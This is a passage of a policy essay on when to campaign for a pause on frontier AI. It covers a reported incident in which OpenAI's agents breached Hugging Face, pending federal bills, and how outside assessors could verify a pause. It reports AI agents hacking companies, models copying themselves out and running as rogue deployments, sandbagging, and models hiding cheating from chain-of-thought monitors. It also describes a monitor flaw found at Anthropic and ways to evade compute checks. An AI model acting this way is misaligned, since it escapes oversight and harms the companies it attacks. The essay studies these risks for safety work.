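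The response in Washington was slower. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. In mid-November the LessWrong post *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) listed the federal bills on AI safety, all of which were still proposals.

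### Ten times as severe by what measure?

Jurkovic gives no measure in his summary, but money is the obvious candidate. OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate the incident, which experts told Forlini was worth $4 million to $15 million. Ten times that is $40 million to $150 million, and including Hugging Face's own losses would raise the threshold. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power to cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, but that was a request for help, not an estimate of the damage.

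One could also count victims. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face and four other services, so an incident ten times as large would have about 50 victims. Deaths don't work as a measure because the Hugging Face incident killed nobody.

None of these quite fits the purpose of the condition, which is to identify when politicians might accept a pause. The number of voters who feel the incident probably matters most for that. Most Americans have never used Hugging Face, so few would probably feel an incident there. If AI agents shut down hospital appointment systems in three states for a day, the incident might cost less than a large theft of company data, but far more people would call their representatives.

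The case for a pause also depends on what caused the incident. It is strongest if the incident shows that a developer can't control its own models. If criminals directed an attack from start to finish, the attack is better evidence for stronger security and restrictions on misuse, even if it caused enormous losses.

### Jurkovic's forecasts

In a comment, Jurkovic gave probabilities for several incidents happening by 1 July 2027, about six weeks after his condition expires. The 12.5% in the table is the product of two of them, a 25% chance of public reports that a model has copied itself out of a company and a 50% chance that the company then can't convince safety researchers that it has found and deleted every copy. The last column is my interpretation.

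| Event by 1 July 2027 | Probability | Ten times as severe as Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| A real company loses days of work defending itself against AI agents | 50% | Not by itself |
| Public reports that a near-frontier model copied itself out uninstructed | 25% | Only if the copies are hard to remove |
| The same, and copies may still be at large | 12.5% | Yes |
| AI agents caught substantially sabotaging safety research, or trying to lay the groundwork for an AI takeover | 30% | Alarming to experts, but with little visible harm |
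| The costliest cyberattack yet (above $10 billion) | 60% | Yes by cost, but people may be to blame |
| A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya | 10% | Yes |
| A blackout of more than a day for over 10 million people in a country at peace | 5% | Yes, if AI caused it |
| An AI-enabled bioweapon that eventually kills more people than Covid | 1% | Yes |

NotPetya was a 2017 attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. That is roughly 700 to 2,500 times the size of the Hugging Face incident, measured by the cost of OpenAI's investigation, so a new record would far exceed the tenfold threshold. NotPetya has held the record for nine years, which makes a 60% chance of a new record within months a bold forecast. Jurkovic's wording also doesn't require that AI play any part in the attack.

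Adding these probabilities up would be a mistake. Some events include others, since any attack ten times as costly as NotPetya also sets a new record. A single attack could also cause both record losses and a blackout. And most of the events become more likely as AI agents get better at hacking while companies contain them badly. Jurkovic warns that his forecasts are correlated.

Suppose only four events would clearly meet the condition: copies at large, the $100 billion cyberattack, the blackout and the bioweapon. Their probabilities sum to 28.5%. The chance of at least one would be 26% if they were independent, and 12.5%, the probability of the most likely event, if they overlapped as much as possible. Since they are positively correlated, the chance should lie between those two figures. Counting any record cyberattack as well raises the range to 60–67%.

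The choice of what to count therefore matters much more than the correlation. The list also has a gap: an AI agent that did $500 million of damage would be costly enough to meet the condition, but it appears only under the first row, with much smaller incidents. I put the chance of an incident that is both severe enough and clearly a failure to control frontier AI at perhaps one in four. Because incidents are correlated, campaigners should expect either a quiet winter or several incidents close together.

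### What the federal bills would do

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* explains that the bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill isn't a pause on AI development or meant to become one, and a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office recommends it as a way to protect the public "without slowing the innovation" that keeps America competitive.

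The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, comes closer. It would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, and Lieu's office describes a graduated response that starts with a slowdown. The Department of Homeland Security could order these steps after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. That damage threshold is about ten times the cost of OpenAI's investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

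But stopping one dangerous system does not necessarily slow the research that produces the next one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the emergency power applies when a "deployed" model causes catastrophic harm. If the final text keeps that limit, the power might not cover an internal research model like the one behind the Hugging Face incident. A company that expects to win a race to superintelligence might also be willing to pay the fine for defying a shutdown order, which is up to $20 million a day.

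A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A company could still use an unreleased model for its own research.

Only the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose a pause. It would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and halt advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The pause would be short if the regulator wrote weak rules in three months, but could last for years if it never agreed on any. ethanelasky considers the bill substantially more ambitious than the other federal proposals.

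All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. A pause would then need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

The administration could move faster, but its powers are less clear. Trump signed an order in June that set up a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on their largest training runs. Forbidding a training run would go much further than requiring a report on it, and companies would probably challenge such an order in court.

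### Do incidents lead to large measures?

Serious incidents sometimes lead to federal action quickly. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, but by June 1962 a Senate committee had badly weakened his bill to regulate it. In July, newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, had nearly reached the American market. In October, President Kennedy signed a much stronger law, which for the first time required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it.

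After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in just 45 days, greatly expanding the government's surveillance powers. Many of its provisions gave officials powers they had already wanted. At that speed, Congress could respond to an incident in May 2027 by August, well before Jurkovic's mid-November deadline.

These cases are famous because they led to action. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a proposal to expand background checks for gun buyers failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The public was shocked and a draft was ready, but the opposition was well organized. A pause on AI would also face rich and organized opponents, and it would be a bigger step than the drug law was, since many politicians believe the country's security depends on staying ahead in AI.

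At the September hearing, the Republican Joni Ernst warned that China wouldn't pause if America did, and the Democrat Gary Peters also worried about falling behind. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. An incident could strengthen either side. If an American company lost control of its own model, it would be harder to argue that racing makes the country safer, but if criminals caused the incident with a Chinese model, Congress might conclude that American companies should go faster.

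That second case is plausible. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), experts expected openly available models, especially Chinese ones, to match within months what OpenAI's models had done.

### Laws that solve the wrong problem

Congress could easily respond to a serious incident without slowing AI. Hawley wants developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. A security executive at the same hearing asked for better sharing of information about attacks, and described an AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. These proposals are sensible responses to hacking, but they would do little about a company whose models are learning to build their successors.

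A rushed law could also do harm. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If Congress had banned such models after an earlier scare, Hugging Face would have had a harder time investigating the attack.

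ethanelasky gives an example from talks with people involved in writing a bill. Some want the government to license outside evaluators, but under conditions that might exclude METR and other experienced nonprofits, such as a requirement to be a for-profit company. A company could then choose a weaker evaluator and point to the licence.

Even an effective emergency law can be used more broadly than legislators intended. The government used the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized this. An expiry date offers some protection, but Congress repeatedly renewed parts of the Patriot Act that were due to expire.

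Jurkovic also expects AI safety to become more polarised. It still divides the parties less than most issues do, and several of the bills have sponsors from both parties. The Sanders-Casar bill comes only from the left, so if it became the main response to an incident, Republicans might come to see any slowdown as a left-wing cause.

### Preparing before the incident

The best reply to these objections is that people should write and debate the law beforehand. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Because they already had a text, Lieu and Moran were able to introduce the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

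The drug law shows the same advantage and its limits. American regulators had kept thalidomide off the market under the old rules by asking for better evidence that it was safe. The law added a different requirement, proof that a drug works, which reformers had already planned. After a crisis, legislators tend to pass the draft that exists, whether or not it fits the crisis, so people who want a pause need a draft that includes one.

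Advocates have not yet agreed on a draft. ethanelasky mentions three rival proposals from advocacy groups, including an international treaty, and hopes for more public debate between them. A usable draft would have to specify which research must stop (including research with unreleased models), who checks that it has stopped, and what conditions must be met before it resumes. Advocates could test a draft on congressional staff now. ethanelasky estimates that reading the bills and meeting a local representative's staff takes several hours, and reports that these staff are keen to hear from people who work at AI companies.

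Jurkovic's condition makes sense for a large lobbying campaign but not for this preparation, which is much less useful if it starts after the incident. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a suitable incident, and that a good draft and friendly staff would raise the chance of a pause afterward from 4% to 12%. Preparing would then raise the chance of a federal pause by two percentage points. That could justify a small, experienced team starting now, while most of those who might join a federal campaign work on the companies or California until an incident happens.

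## Technical work: outside assessments, access and alignment

Jurkovic wants technical people outside the companies to measure what a pause would limit, because a pause would do little good if nobody could tell whether companies were keeping to it. He also wants them to gather evidence of risk that could persuade people to pause.

### What outsiders would measure

To measure the first quantity, AI progress, assessors would run every new model, released or not, through the same tests and compare its scores with those of earlier models. They would need access to internal models and to the tools that company staff use with them. Under a pause, companies would want low scores instead of the high ones they want now, so they might hand over a weakened version. The model might also recognize the test and do badly on purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats an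 unexplained jump in scores only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources used to develop it.

Automation of research is harder to measure. Assessors could read the logs of AI agents, count how many experiments people still design, and see how much a team slows down when it works without AI for a week. METR recommended in March 2025 that the US government measure automation inside the leading developers. A company could mislead assessors by offering a staff survey instead of logs, or by keeping a person nominally in charge who approves whatever the AI proposes. METR distrusts staff surveys partly because it found it hard to get calibrated answers in its own earlier research.

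The third quantity is how a company divides its compute between training new models, running experiments, safety work and serving customers. Assessors would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, plus invoices and electricity bills to check that the records are complete. A company could label capabilities experiments as safety work or rent undeclared chips. This is the least tested of the three measurements, since Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of its compute split between safety and capabilities.

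### Checking a pause within the United States

In a comment on LessWrong, Jurkovic argues that outside evaluators could mostly verify a US pause with kinds of access that companies have already given them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes good precedents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where evaluators had access to the most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. But verifying a pause would also require some access beyond what the report describes.

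| What assessors would check | Closest precedent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of internal models | METR's tests at four companies | Tests of every new model |
| Automation of research | METR's study of Anthropic | Studies of the other companies |
| Division of compute | Anthropic's data on training compute | A full breakdown and independent records |
| Whether a training run has stopped | None reported | Live data from the computing clusters |

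Most of the access that outside assessors still lack is the kind they have already had, but for longer and at more companies. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research includes full-time auditors inside AI companies, and the US has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also suggests having an AI system screen a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to confirm that the AI screens all the code and that nobody has tricked it.

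Small experiments are a bigger problem. Scher cites a study of the improvements in method behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those improvements took less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a "frontier" model is 100,000 times higher. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters.

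A pause could still work without catching every small experiment. Many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large models, so a company eventually has to try them at a scale that inspectors can see. Large companies also employ many people who might report a violation. Jurkovic's claim is therefore plausible for a pause that stops large training runs and limits automated research at known companies, but much less plausible for a ban on all research into better methods.

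### Checking a global pause

Jurkovic thinks a global pause would depend more on hardware checks, such as confirming that a chip is used only for inference (running a trained model) and not for training. American inspectors can't expect to walk around a Chinese company as METR walks around Anthropic, and neither government would trust the other's word.

One check relies on the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the same model, whereas a small group can answer a user's question (inference) on its own. Slow cables between groups of chips would therefore prevent large-scale training with the methods of 2025 but still allow inference, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote.

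A determined government might get around this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such a government could split a training run across several innocuous-looking data centres or disguise training as inference. Reinforcement learning makes the disguise easier, because much of it is a model attempting tasks, which is inference. More effective checks would take at least two years to develop, so even if a full programme started now, they would be ready at the end of 2028 at the earliest, after Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence.

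Even a perfect inference-only check would not stop automated research, because AI that can do the research itself uses inference to think of ideas and write code. Inspectors would then have to know what the models were working on, and Scher thinks proving to outsiders that this monitoring is complete would be much harder than building it. Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially if AI can do research before an agreement starts, because a covert project would then need only chips and no human experts.

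Governments could start a global pause before the hardware is ready by keeping inspectors at data centres or switching chips off, as the draft treaty proposes. They could also open their research to each other. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project in which American and Chinese researchers could see practically all of each other's frontier research, and the two governments would discuss banning anything that worried them. Cotra calls this degree of transparency truly radical. Governments would catch dangerous ideas earlier this way than by checking chips, but a country could still hide a project from its partner.

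### Evidence from inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get roughly the same access as an employee, usually while working in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first one, which took place in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting could make the systems misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have noticed the flaw.

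For the second project, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI looking into the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In October, METR announced a third project in its *Updates*, in which one person from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

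These projects dealt mostly with incidents and safeguards. To look for misalignment, assessors would also test models at several stages of training, since a model may behave well by the end only because it has learned how to pass the tests. Hidden capabilities are even harder to detect. Assessors can retrain a model to perform as well as it can and see whether its scores rise, but no known method can establish an upper limit on its capabilities.

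In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that people are too quick to talk about verifying safety claims, because the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work.

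Evidence from outside assessments may not help a campaign for a pause. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe is a good argument for delaying one. But METR's spring study of four companies concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people knowing. Unless assessors publish both kinds of finding, nobody will have reason to believe the alarming ones.

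### Terms, independence and capacity

Assessors can work inside a company only as long as the company lets them, and the terms have varied. METR let companies withdraw from its spring study without METR announcing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) admits that METR's need for good working relationships influenced this choice and made METR slower to contest redactions. In some cases METR refrained from making an unflattering claim.

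Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR published its study of Anthropic's research under better terms, which let it disclose any redactions.

METR also restricts information internally, using six confidentiality levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. This makes companies more willing to share secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work.

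Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under accountants' independence rules. METR also has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. When Amodei promised to embed evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

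Gyges is right about authority, because an organisation that a company can expel is better at finding problems than at forcing anyone to fix them. A pause would therefore also need a regulator or a contract with penalties. The objection about independence has been weaker since November, when METR publicly criticized Anthropic's redactions and its risk report. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a route to the company's board when managers ignore a serious concern.

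Compulsory assessments would also be fairer, since voluntary ones risk embarrassing the companies that cooperate while the others escape scrutiny. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. These would greatly increase demand for evaluators, and there are already too few. Häggström's *The situation we are in* reproduces a complaint, apparently from someone at METR, that evaluators are struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

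It would take about 13 people to keep a team the size of METR's at Anthropic (two and a half full-time people) at each of the five companies that California's pacing bill would cover. Investigating incidents and testing monitoring systems would take more. Hiring is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The people need to understand frontier research, and the companies can pay them very well to do that research instead.

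Federal licensing rules could make the shortage worse if they excluded nonprofits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three organisations the company was working with in October: METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Only Accenture is for-profit. Conflict-of-interest rules and a competence test would screen out bad evaluators without excluding the most experienced ones.

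### What company staff can do

Jurkovic asks technical staff to give outside assessors as much access and time as they need. An engineer can't hand over data that the company has decided to withhold, but can explain what is missing from a log or suggest a better question. Managers can do more by giving assessors the same access as a senior safety researcher and requiring a reason for each refusal. This delays other work somewhat, but the delay matters little if the company is about to slow down anyway.

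He also wants staff to make their companies more willing to give up resources, including compute, for safety. Cotra's assumptions about Anthropic's doubled pace suggest that if the company moved a fifth of its experiment compute from capabilities to safety, its pace would fall from 2 to about 1.84 times the old one, or to 1.7 if the AI agents' labour on capabilities also fell by a fifth. A company whose rivals are a few months behind could probably accept that slowdown.

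Developers can also forgo a capability for the sake of safety. Jurkovic's example is "CoT monitorability", which means that a person or another AI can read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. METR (2026) experimented with this by having one model watch another for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task. How often the monitor caught it depended on the relative strength of the two models. METR also measured how much seeing the written reasoning helped the monitor.

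Monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalized a model whenever it wrote that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to keep cheating without writing down its intent. The same year, Anthropic researchers found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint hidden in a question, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Monitoring probably works better on long, difficult plans, because a model can hardly carry them out without writing down some of the steps.

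A company could lose even this partial protection by letting its models reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read, which might be faster or more capable than reasoning in words. A company that keeps its models reasoning in words gives up that possible gain, while a rival may take it. Readable reasoning is therefore a good subject for an agreement between companies, and embedded assessors could check compliance by reading samples of the reasoning and examining what the training rewards.

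### Alignment research in case no pause comes

Jurkovic wants some people to keep working on alignment, especially for the first AI systems that can do research. These systems would probably help align their successors, so a flaw in them could spread. They might also produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong. Researchers can prepare by giving AI systems problems with known answers, planting errors to see whether they report them, and checking whether they try as hard on safety as on capabilities. If all the campaigns together have a 15% chance of winning a pause in time, people will need this work in the other 85% of cases. Control research could help if alignment fails.

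The objection is that alignment research may be too slow. A six-month project that starts in January 2027 ends in July, when AI may already be transforming research, and a company then has to adopt the results. Success would also be hard to recognize because a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to game them, as Cotra notes. Jurkovic advises researchers to treat a project of several months as probably one of their last before AI automates such work.

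This is a strong objection to starting a broad new research programme, but a weaker one to testing the AI systems that companies already use for research. Someone inside a company could find a flaw in one of them and get it fixed within weeks. A pause would also give the slower projects time to finish, so alignment researchers have their own reason to help the assessors.
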